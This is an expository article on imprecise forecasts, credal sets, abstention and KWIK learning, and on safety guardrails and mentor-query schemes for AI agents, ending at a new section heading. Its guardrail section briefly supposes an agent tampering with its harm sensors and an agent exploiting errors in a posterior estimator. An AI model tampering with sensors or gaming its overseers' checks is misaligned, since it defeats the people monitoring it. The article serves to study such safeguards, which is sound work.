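# Worst-case and interval forecasts for AI systems that must admit what they do not know

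## What a single probability leaves out

A probabilistic forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to something that may or may not happen, such as rain tomorrow, a loan default or a tumour in a scan. Most forecasting software produces a *precise forecast*, which gives each possible outcome one such number, with the numbers adding up to 1. An *imprecise forecast* gives a range or a set of probabilities instead, such as "between 0.2 and 0.6". Philosophers and statisticians developed imprecise forecasts for cases where the evidence does not single out one number. Machine-learning researchers took them up later, partly for safety, since a medical or driving system ought to behave differently when its evidence is weak.

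### The same 50% twice

Take a coin that someone has tossed 10,000 times, with about 5,000 heads. A forecaster gives heads a probability of 50% on the next toss. Now take an unfamiliar device with one button and two lamps, red and green. Nobody has ever pressed the button. The forecaster has no reason to favour either colour, and so gives red 50% as well. (Equal probabilities for possibilities that the evidence does not tell apart: this is the principle of indifference, which goes back to Laplace.)

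The two probabilities are equal but rest on different amounts of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. The evidence is balanced in both cases, but it has weight only for the coin. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can resolve only the doubt about the word by looking it up. That doubt is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more evidence. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance in the thing being forecast, and the technical literature calls it aleatoric uncertainty. The boundary between the two kinds can move. For example,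 two classes of object may overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly once a second is added, in which case the apparent chance was really missing information.

Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, repeats an argument by the philosopher Henry Kyburg against ignoring the difference. Suppose a forecaster treats the device exactly like the coin, with a 50% chance of red on every press and each press independent of the others. The forecaster must then assign a probability above 0.999 to getting between 498,000 and 502,000 red lights in a million presses. Someone who has never seen the device work has no grounds for being that sure.

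Defenders of precise probability can rightly reply that the forecaster need not treat the presses as independent, and can instead spread belief evenly over every possible long-run share of red, from 0 to 1. The first forecast is still 50%, but a single red light now moves the next forecast to two thirds, whereas one more head moves the coin's forecast only from 0.5 to about 0.50005. Spreading belief this way also lowers the probability of landing in that narrow window after a million presses to about 0.4%. Philosophers call the coin's stability under new evidence resiliency. A precise forecaster's full state of belief therefore distinguishes the coin from the device, but the distinction is lost when the forecaster reports only the average over all possible shares. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, that average is one half whether belief is spread evenly over every bias or placed entirely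 on a fair coin.

An even spread of belief has its own weakness, because the probabilities it gives depend on how the unknown quantity is described. Suppose a cube has an edge between 1 and 2 centimetres. Spreading belief evenly over edge lengths gives a 50% probability that the edge is below 1.5 centimetres, or equivalently that the volume is below 3.375 cubic centimetres. Spreading belief evenly over volumes, from 1 to 8 cubic centimetres, gives the same event a probability of about 34%. The two forecasts disagree, even though ignorance of the edge is the same as ignorance of the volume. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) makes the general objection that a set encodes ignorance directly, as an absence of knowledge, while a probability distribution carries assumptions that go beyond separating the plausible from the implausible.

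*Calibration* does not distinguish ignorance from chance either. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Suppose half of a thousand sealed devices always light red and the other half always light green. Someone who gives red 50% on the first press of each is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who gives heads 50% on a thousand fair coins. That may be all that matters to a person who has to place one bet now, and Bayesians often argue this way. The argument loses its force when the system can refuse the bet, postpone it, or first press the button once, which would reveal the colour that device always lights.

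### Sets of probabilities

The usual way to represent this difference is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that the evidence has not ruled out. (A distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome.) The set is usually closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of any two distributions in it. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. Halpern compares the pair to the bid and ask prices of a stock. On that reading, the lower probability of red is the most that a cautious trader would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if red comes up, and the upper probability is the least that the trader would accept to sell one.

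With two outcomes, the probability of red fixes the whole distribution, so a credal set is an interval between 0 and 1. The coin's set is the single point 0.5, and the device's set is the whole interval from 0 to 1. If the manufacturer guarantees at least a 60% chance of red, the device's set shrinks to the interval from 0.6 to 1, and the probability of green lies between 0 and 0.4. In general, the upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. The *vacuous forecast* keeps every probability from 0 to 1, so no observation can prove it wrong.

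Halpern's example with three outcomes is a bag of 100 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other seventy are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.7 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0.7 |
| Blue or yellow | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red or blue | 0.3 | 1 |

An equilateral triangle with corners labelled red, blue and yellow can show every possible distribution as a point. The red corner means red is certain, and the centre gives each colour a probability of one third. The bag's credal set is a straight segment parallel to the blue–yellow side, three tenths of the way up towards the red corner. The segment runs from the case where the bag holds 70 blue marbles and no yellow to the case where it holds 70 yellow and no blue. A precise forecast is a single point, and the vacuous forecast is the whole triangle.

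*Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the randomness inside each distribution represents chance, while the extent of the set represents epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance. The probability that the next marble is red is known to be exactly 0.3, so the only uncertainty about red is chance. For blue, the bounds on the probability are 0.7 apart, and that gap reflects ignorance. Measuring the ignorance in a whole set is harder. The bag's segment has length but no area, so a measure based on area would be zero. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* also reports an earlier finding that volume is of limited use when there are more than two classes.

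Intervals also lose information. Halpern gives the example of two further bags, each with 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. One holds at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow, and the other holds exactly as many blue as yellow. Every event has the same lower and upper probability in both. If someone then draws a marble and announces that it is not red, the probability of blue is exactly one half for the bag with equal numbers, but could be anything from 0 to 1 for the other. A builder who expects new evidence should therefore store the set of probability distributions and not only its bounds.

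Even a credal set leaves out some of what a forecaster knows, so the width of its interval is a useful but crude warning sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts an example by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin about three tennis matches. In the first, the players are evenly matched. In the second, the forecaster has never heard of either player. In the third, one player is far better, but the forecaster does not know which. A precise forecast is 50% for all three. An interval forecast separates the even match from the other two, but it gives those two nearly the same wide range, because a convex set that includes "almost certain to win" and "almost certain to lose" must also include everything in between. A probability distribution over the possible chances of winning would distinguish all three matches.

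Doubts about using a single probability are old. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, let alone measured, though it is unclear whether he would have approved of sets of probabilities. From the 1970s, the philosopher Isaac Levi held that refusing to give a definite probability can be a clear-headed judgement that the evidence does not warrant one. Levi named credal sets and required them to be convex. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* built a theory of statistics on such sets, and its title made "imprecise probability" the common term. Machine learning adopted credal sets more recently, mainly to represent epistemic uncertainty, as *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes.

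### What an unsure system can report

Ask a system for the colour of the next marble from the first bag, and it has four kinds of output to choose from.

- A middling probability: blue, 0.35. This is the indifference answer, and it looks just like the forecast for a bag with exactly 35 blue marbles.
- An interval: blue, between 0 and 0.7.
- A set of answers: "blue or yellow". This set contains the right colour with a probability of exactly 0.7, whatever the proportions.
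- "I don't know", or *abstention*: the system declines to answer or passes the question to someone else.

A vacuous forecast describes a state of knowledge, whereas abstention is an action. People often confuse the two, but either can occur without the other. A system that knows a coin is fair may still decline to call it if a wrong call would have serious consequences. A doctor with no idea which of two treatments is better may have to choose one anyway. A decision rule connects the forecast to the action, and the builder has to choose that rule separately. A set of answers is also ambiguous. It may reflect known probabilities rather than ignorance, as when a system predicts that a fair die will land on one of five faces, which has a probability of five sixths. It may also be a way to abstain, as when some image classifiers return an empty set for an input that resembles nothing in their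 training data.

The word *coverage* has two meanings in this field, which causes confusion. When a system may abstain, coverage is the share of questions it answers. A system that answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 570 of those right has 60% coverage and 95% accuracy on the questions it answered. For prediction sets, coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer, so if 900 of 1,000 sets contain it, coverage is 90%. A cautious system therefore has lower coverage in the first sense, because it answers fewer questions, and higher coverage in the second, because it lists more answers in each set. Listing every possible answer guarantees 100% coverage, but the resulting sets are useless. Average coverage can also mislead, since 90% overall could mean 99% on the easy half of the questions and 81% on the hard half, a difference that matters to a patient whose case is in the hard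 half.

### What a guarantee rests on

Methods for producing imprecise forecasts often come with a mathematical guarantee, and each guarantee depends on an assumption about the source of the data. The most common is *realizability*, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly true. For a learner that assigns probabilities to its hypotheses, *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines this condition as the true environment having at least some probability at the outset.

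The device might light red once, then green twice, red four times, green eight times, and so on, doubling each run. A learner assumes that presses are independent and that red has a fixed long-run share, which it only has to estimate. None of its hypotheses is true. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the colour that is about to stop, and its forecasts then stay wrong for much of the next run, which is twice as long. With more data, the learner's belief concentrates and its measured epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero, but its forecasts keep failing. A credal set built from the same hypotheses would normally shrink in the same way, so replacing one number with a range gives no protection if all the hypotheses are wrong.

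Hüllermeier and Waegeman think it safe to assume that very flexible learners, such as neural networks, have some hypothesis close to the best possible predictor, but only if the source of the data does not change. Swapping a coin halfway through breaks that condition, and so does a new kind of case that was absent from the training data. A learner that is part of its environment is also too small to hold a complete model of it. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, add that realizability fails when the environment contains other agents as capable as the learner, such as one that can predict what the learner will do.

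Kosoy and Pathak describe two alternatives to assuming realizability. One is to assume nothing about the environment and guarantee only relative performance, for example that the learner will do nearly as well as the best strategy on a fixed list. That guarantee holds whatever happens, but it is of little use if every strategy on the list is poor, and such guarantees are difficult to obtain outside ordinary prediction from labelled examples. The other is to assume that a partial description is true. Such a hypothesis, called an *incomplete model*, constrains some features of the data ("red has a chance of at least 60% on each press") and leaves the rest open. Mathematically, it is a credal set. An imagined adversary may pick a different distribution from the set on every round, and the learner has to do about as well as someone who knew the true description from the start but not the adversary's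 choices. This is a weaker assumption than realizability, though the true description still has to be on the learner's list.

### The choices a builder faces

The builder must first decide how far to trust the available hypotheses. If there is good reason to believe that the truth is on a known list, the system can answer when the hypotheses not yet ruled out agree, and stay silent when they don't. If silence is too blunt, the builder can keep a set of probabilities, but must then decide which distributions to include and how evidence should change the set. A builder who distrusts every complete hypothesis can use incomplete models, and one who distrusts all models can rely on guarantees about error rates or relative performance. Neural networks also raise a practical difficulty, because a standard network produces a single distribution and the builder needs a way to get an interval from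 it.

A system that forecasts with intervals needs a rule for how wide an interval may be before the system offers several answers or none, and a scoring method that does not reward vagueness. If the system uses a language model, its builder must also find out how far to trust the model's own tendency to withhold answers, and whether intervals constructed around its outputs are any better. All of this takes computation and leaves some questions unanswered, so the builder has to ask whether it works better than a single well-calibrated probability with a sensible threshold for abstaining.

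## Withholding a forecast when the surviving hypotheses disagree

The most direct way to build a system that admits ignorance is to give it a list of hypotheses and cross out each one that past observations contradict. For a new question, the system computes the forecast of every surviving hypothesis. If the lowest and highest forecasts differ by no more than a set tolerance, it reports both. Otherwise, it abstains. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and three surviving hypotheses put the chance of rain at 0.62, 0.65 and 0.70. The system can answer "between 0.62 and 0.70". If the lowest forecast were 0.30, it would abstain. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the true probability lies between the two reported numbers, so any number in that range is off by no more than the tolerance.

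### Cases that the training data leave open

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats this kind of caution as a safety problem called inductive ambiguity identification. The aim is a system that detects when the training data don't determine an input's correct label, and that consults a person only when necessary. The paper illustrates the problem with an old parable in which the US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does suspiciously well, but it has only learned to measure brightness, because someone photographed all the Soviet tanks on a sunny day and all the American tanks on a cloudy day. The paper also describes a similar case that Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, reported from his own laboratory. A classifier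 there recognised types of bug by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, which differed from one day's batch to the next.

In the tank story, the hypotheses "the label depends on the tank" and "the label depends on the light" both fit every photograph. Their predictions differ only for an American tank in sunshine or a Soviet tank under cloud, and the training set has neither. More photographs from the same two days would not separate them, and the network would score perfectly on held-back photographs from those days. The Army needed a system that could recognise this gap and ask for the label of one photograph of an American tank in sunshine.

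Taylor and colleagues considered the standard tools inadequate. In active learning, a learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and requests the labels that would separate them. Its guarantees, however, usually assumed either a very simple set of hypotheses or test data from the same source as the training data. The Soviets might break the second assumption by disguising their tanks once they learn of the network. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time, relies on a similar assumption about the data. It is also wrong about 5% of the time, and in the settings that worried MIRI one error could be too many. They wanted a guarantee of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes," and pointed to an existing framework with guarantees of that kind.

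### The "Knows What It Knows" game

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) takes the idea from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and explores more efficiently if it can distinguish what it has learned from what it has not. The paper describes the learner's task as a game, usually called KWIK.

1. The learner and the environment both know the list of hypotheses H, a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ.
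2. The environment picks one hypothesis from the list as the truth, and may pick whichever is worst for the learner.
3. In each round the environment picks an input, again as unhelpfully as it likes. The learner gives a forecast or stays silent.
4. If a forecast misses the truth by more than ε, the learner loses the whole game. If the learner stays silent, it gets to see the answer.

The learner must keep its chance of losing below δ and its number of silences under a fixed limit, whatever inputs arrive. KWIK borrows from two older models in learning theory. In the "probably approximately correct" model, a learner trains first and must then be accurate, but the inputs all come from one fixed distribution. The mistake-bound model allows hostile inputs but only limits the number of mistakes. KWIK also allows hostile inputs, but it forbids mistakes and limits silences instead. It therefore still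 applies when the learner's own behaviour changes what it sees next, as with the disguised tanks.

With a finite list of |H| hypotheses and noise-free answers, the learner stays silent at most |H| − 1 times. It keeps every hypothesis that matches all the answers so far. If these agree on a new input, the learner gives their shared prediction, which must be right because the true hypothesis is among them. If any two disagree, the learner stays silent and then sees the answer, which contradicts at least one of the two. Each silence therefore removes at least one hypothesis, and never the true one, so after |H| − 1 silences only the true hypothesis would be left and the learner would always predict.

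Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with one troublemaker and one peacemaker among its regulars. A fight breaks out whenever the troublemaker is there without the peacemaker. The owner doesn't know who they are and wants to predict whether tonight's group will fight. With ten regulars there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, so the owner has to withhold a forecast at most 89 times, whereas an owner who memorised the outcome for each possible group might have to do so 1,024 times. One observed outcome often rules out far more than one pair. If Ann, Bob and Carol fight, the troublemaker must be one of those three and the peacemaker one of the other seven, which leaves 21 pairs. The owner can then be certain that any group without Ann, Bob and Carol will be peaceful.

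Infinite lists can work too if the hypotheses have enough structure. Suppose the cost of crossing a road is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. A road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. A road with features (0, 1, 1) must then cost 2 whatever the weights are, because its features are the difference between the other two. These costs don't determine the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1), so the learner withholds a forecast. With d features, it withholds at most d forecasts. Li and colleagues compare this with a learner that fits plausible weights and always forecasts from them. In their example, that learner has walked a route costing 13 and estimates that an untried route costs 14. The untried route costs 12, but the learner never takes it and so never corrects its estimate.

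A learner must withhold more forecasts when outcomes are noisy. If the answer is a probability and the learner sees only whether the event happened, no single observation can rule a hypothesis out. Estimating the bias of one coin to within ε, with at most a δ chance of failure, takes up to ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) withheld forecasts, which is 738 when ε and δ are both 0.05. To choose between two forecasters, Li and colleagues add up each one's squared errors over the rounds in which they disagreed, and eventually discard the one with the larger total. The chance of discarding the accurate one is at most exp(−S/8), where S is the sum of the squared gaps between their forecasts. If the forecasts are always 0.8 apart, 58 withheld forecasts bring that chance below 1%. If they are 0.1 apart, it takes about 3,700. In *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem*, Diuk, Li and Leffler study how to learn such probabilistic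 hypotheses in the KWIK framework. They prove an upper bound on the number of forecasts their algorithm withholds and a matching lower bound, so a better algorithm could not substantially reduce that number.

### The price of never being wrong

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 items is positive, and there are 1,000 hypotheses, one for each item that it could be. When a new item arrives, one surviving hypothesis labels it positive and all the others label it negative. A learner that must not err withholds its forecast, then learns that the label is negative, which removes one hypothesis. In the worst case, this happens 999 times. A learner that is allowed to err can call every item negative until the positive one arrives. It makes one mistake on that item and then knows the label of every item.

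In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use this example to argue for a compromise. The gap is just as wide for other simple classes, such as Li and colleagues' example of rules that require several yes-or-no features to be present together. With 40 features to choose from, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong can have to withhold a prediction on the order of a million times.

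The compromise is to allow a small number of mistakes, k, and minimise the silences. With one mistake allowed, the learner counts the surviving hypotheses on each side of a new question. If the minority has fewer than √|H| members, the learner gives the majority's answer, and otherwise it stays silent. Every silence before the first mistake removes at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| of these silences. A mistake means the minority was right, so fewer than √|H| hypotheses survive it, and the learner can finish with the no-mistake method in at most √|H| further silences. The total is at most 2√|H|, and adjusting the threshold as the list shrinks lowers this bound to about √(2|H|). For k mistakes, a similar argument gives (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)) silences. At the other extreme, a learner that always follows the majority is never silent, and each mistake it makes at least halves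 the list.

| Mistakes allowed | Silences that are enough for any 1,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | 63 (about 45 with the adjusted threshold) |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues relate these numbers to the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, the only safe method is to try every floor in turn. With two, you can skip several floors at a time until the first egg breaks, then test the floors you last skipped one by one.

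The general method has to count hypotheses, which is impractical when there are exponentially many, but the paper also gives fast algorithms for two classes of hypotheses. One class consists of rules of the form "positive if any of these features is present". With n features, a standard learner may make n mistakes. The paper's algorithm makes M mistakes, where M is at most n/2, and withholds at most n − 2M forecasts. It does better whenever withholding a forecast is less harmful than making a mistake.

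Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on which mistakes it permits. In the example of the 1,000 items, the single permitted mistake falls on the only positive item. If the items are drug combinations and the positive one is lethal, the learner that is allowed one mistake misses the lethal combination, and asking a pharmacist 999 questions to avoid that may be worthwhile.

### Weighing the hypotheses

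Crossing out hypotheses is too crude when they are probabilistic, and it is more natural to weigh them. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a prior weight before seeing any data. It then multiplies that weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to the data and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights. Averaging the hypotheses' forecasts by posterior weight gives a precise forecast. The worst-case version drops the hypotheses whose posterior weight has become very low and takes the lowest or highest forecast among the rest.

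Both versions need some assumption that links the prior to the truth. Jessica Taylor, the first author of the 2016 agenda, proposed one in a talk from the same year, which appeared in writing as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. Let f stand for a complete way of labelling all inputs, Q for the system's prior over such labellings, and P for an unknown "true" prior from which the world draws its labelling. The grain-of-truth assumption is that, for some number k,

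Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f.

This means the system's prior is a mixture that includes the true prior with a weight of at least 1/k. Adding up the inequality over all labellings that lead to a disaster shows that the disaster's true probability is at most k times the probability the system's prior gives it. If the system's prior gives the disaster a probability of one in a million, and k is 100, the true probability is at most one in 10,000. A poor prior requires a larger k, so the builder has to demand much smaller probabilities before letting the system act. If P puts all its weight on a single labelling, the assumption becomes ordinary realizability with a prior weight of at least 1/k. Taylor wanted a learner that does almost as well as if it knew P, and reported early results suggesting that this was possible in some cases, though the work was unfinished at the time.

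*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) turns the worst case over well-supported hypotheses into a rule for when to ask. The learner imitates a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job. Each hypothesis is a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. The learner ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α is 0.05, the learner keeps the first three models and drops the last, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 times the total weight of 1.

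For each action, the imitator then finds the lowest probability that any remaining model assigns to it, and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to decide with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with 0.3, and asks with 0.2. If one model gave left a probability of 1 and the other gave right a probability of 1, the imitator would always ask. If both models gave each direction 0.5, it would choose at random and never ask, so ordinary chance in the demonstrator's behaviour does not trigger queries.

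The rule is safe because, if the demonstrator's true policy is among the remaining models, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When queried actions are included, any action is at most 1 + q times as likely as under the demonstrator, where q is the probability of asking. Cohen and colleagues prove that q tends to zero and give an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. Unlike earlier theory on imitation, their result does not require the environment to restart. The main assumption is that the demonstrator's policy is on a countable list, such as the list of all computer programs.

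A toy example applies the method to a travel agency that chooses restaurants for three demanding clients, using about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator queried the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients need a recommendation in only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator queried about 4% of the recommendations. The models included the true demonstrator, and the example was built to suit the method, so the result shows how often the rule leads to queries under favourable conditions.

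### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the same ranking rule in a guardrail, which checks each action an AI agent proposes and blocks those too likely to cause harm. They picture a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, one of which is correct. If the committee averages its members' risk estimates, low estimates from the others can outweigh the warning of a correct member who foresees disaster. If it uses the highest estimate instead, it can't underestimate the risk.

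The theorem makes this precise for theories that are not equally credible. Let p be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the builder will accept. If α is smaller than δ × p, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that, at every moment and for every proposed action, the true probability of harm is no higher than the highest estimate from the theories that pass the ranking rule.

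The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. When the data come from the true theory, this quantity does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If the stock had a better than 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting price, buying it and waiting to sell at that price would be profitable on average. The chance of such a rise is therefore at most 1%, and in general the chance of ever reaching 1/δ times the starting price is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never drops below δ × p. In that case the true theory always passes, because δ × p is above α and the weights add up to 1.

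The data need not be independent, and the agent's actions may influence them, but the true theory must be on a countable list with positive prior weight, and the guardrail must be able to compute the posteriors. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version for independent data from a fixed source, using the single theory that maximises posterior weight times probability of harm. This version holds once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

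The guarantee also requires great caution. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million and the builder accepts a 1% chance of failure, α must be below one in a hundred million. Almost any theory can then block an action unless the data have made it extremely improbable.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in an experiment where an agent plays a slot machine with ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. The average payout of an arm is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and all 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at the start. If a single payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most lucrative arms are also the most dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls with several guardrails. One averaged over the posterior, others took the worst case with different values of α, and one used the true theory,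 which would not be available in practice.

With α close to 0, the worst-case guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the simple average, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore applies only when α is so low that the guardrail rejects almost every action. In this experiment, a precise forecast with a strict threshold did about as well as the worst case at any setting that left the agent useful. Any method needs a carefully chosen threshold. Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per pull, because 25 such pulls would carry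 a 93% risk of an explosion.

The worst case has a clearer advantage when no data can separate two theories. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record harm. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit every observation equally well, so their relative weight stays at its prior value. An averaging guardrail might then give the first theory too little weight to stop the agent from tampering with the sensors. With a small enough α, the worst-case guardrail very probably keeps both theories, and it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering counts as harm under the first theory. The tank story has the same structure, since brightness and tank type fit the data equally well.

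### Asking a mentor before an irreversible step

Blocking an action does little harm when the AI is playing a slot machine, but a surgical robot can't stop halfway through an operation, so someone has to take over. The robot also can't learn by trial and error, because an untried action may be excellent or fatal and its own experience gives it no way to tell which. Benjamin Plaut and co-authors at Berkeley have studied how much help a learner like this needs.

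In this model, a learner faces T situations in a row, each described by n numbers. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the learner never sees, and the product of these probabilities for the actions taken is the chance of getting through all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the learner's. The key assumption, local generalization, is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe in the current round by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

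*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first proves that this is not enough. If the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor a question tends to 0, the learner's worst-case regret tends to 1, which means the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. There are more sections than questions, so the learner often has to guess. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but together they make catastrophe nearly certain.

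Performance improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are recoverable. A class is simple enough if it has finite Littlestone dimension, or if it has finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how rich a class is. Under these conditions, the total regret over T rounds and the share of rounds in which the system asks the mentor a question both tend to zero as T grows. The regret shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)).

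Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments where some steps can never be undone. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The system then searches the past situations in which it asked for help because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor took that same action. If even the most similar one is further away than a threshold, the system asks again. Otherwise it acts, except that it occasionally asks at random to keep the learning algorithm up to date. The ordinary algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how bad each one can be. The number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)), while the harm from each shrinks as T^(−2/(2n+2)), so the total harm shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). From this they derive that the number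 of questions and the reward lost relative to the mentor both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

That exponent is below 1, so the learner eventually becomes self-sufficient, but this can take a very long time. Leaving out constant factors, a million rounds would take about 32,000 questions if one number describes each situation, 100,000 if two do, and more than half a million if ten do. With ten numbers, the share of rounds with a question would fall to 1% only after about 10^44 rounds. These are worst-case figures for a learner that starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial data set would improve them a lot. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs exact distances between situations. This amounts to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

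Earlier guarantees of this type covered only a finite number of situations, where a learner can eventually ask about every one. Unlike in the newer result, the learner in one of these, which Vanessa Kosoy proved in 2019, can end up better than its mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

Mentors may also be wrong or expensive. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats a mentor's answer as evidence that the learner can buy and then correct. One model learns how to correct each mentor's answers, and another estimates how useful an answer would be before the learner buys it. The regret bound counts both poor purchases and the errors made while the first model is still learning the corrections. It assumes that, for each mentor, a single fixed linear rule gives the best available correction in every context. This assumption is similar to realizability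 but weaker, since the rule need not describe the mentor's errors exactly.

### Where the method breaks down

All these guarantees assume some form of realizability, either for the world or for the mentor. Suppose the tank classifier has only hypotheses about brightness, with slightly different cut-offs. They all label an American tank in sunlight as Soviet, so the system gives the wrong answer with full confidence. In the KWIK game, the learner sees the correct answer only after declining to give one, so nothing corrects an error on which all the hypotheses agree. Random checks, like those in the 2025 algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, would at least expose the error.

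When answers are noise-free, observations that eliminate every hypothesis show that the truth was not on the list. Bayesian weights give no such signal, because they are rescaled to add up to 1 no matter how badly every hypothesis has done. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior then settles on the theories closest to the truth, even if those are far from it. Li and colleagues left the case of a missing true hypothesis as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári proposed a version of KWIK for it in 2011, but according to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the hypotheses are linear. Incomplete models are another way to handle a missing true hypothesis.

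A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one, but it also makes the system withhold forecasts more often. If the list contains every possible yes-or-no labelling of the inputs, the surviving labellings split evenly on any input the system has not yet seen, so it can give answers only for inputs it has already seen. To get forecasts for new inputs, a builder has to leave some hypotheses out, and one of those could be the true one. Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem with caution, which is that a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

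Limited computation also restricts the list of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for small finite lists and for linear rules with few features. For neural networks, engineers often compare a handful of separately trained networks instead. These networks are a sample of the surviving hypotheses, and nothing guarantees that the sample includes the true one. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate the posteriors, and then ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit the estimator's errors.

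A system may also stay silent forever. The KWIK limit on silences holds because the system receives an answer after each one. A system that stays silent about an event ten years away gets no answer for ten years, and its list of hypotheses does not shrink in the meantime. In the imitation setting of Cohen and colleagues, the system eventually stops asking questions because the demonstrator's choice is direct evidence about the point on which the models disagree. Evidence about harm can be much less direct. If two theories agree on everything the system can observe and disagree only on whether an unrecorded effect counts as harm, more observations of the same kind will not settle the question. The system will stay silent on it until someone supplies a different kind of evidence or decides which theory to drop.

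## Building a set of probabilities and updating it on evidence

Often a builder has only a count of past outcomes, such as 3 failures in 10 trials, rather than a list of hypotheses to eliminate. To forecast with an interval, the builder must choose a credal set (a set of probability distributions) before the data arrive, and a rule for updating it afterwards. A carelessly chosen set may never narrow, however much data arrives, and even a sensible one can widen after new evidence.

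### From counts to an interval

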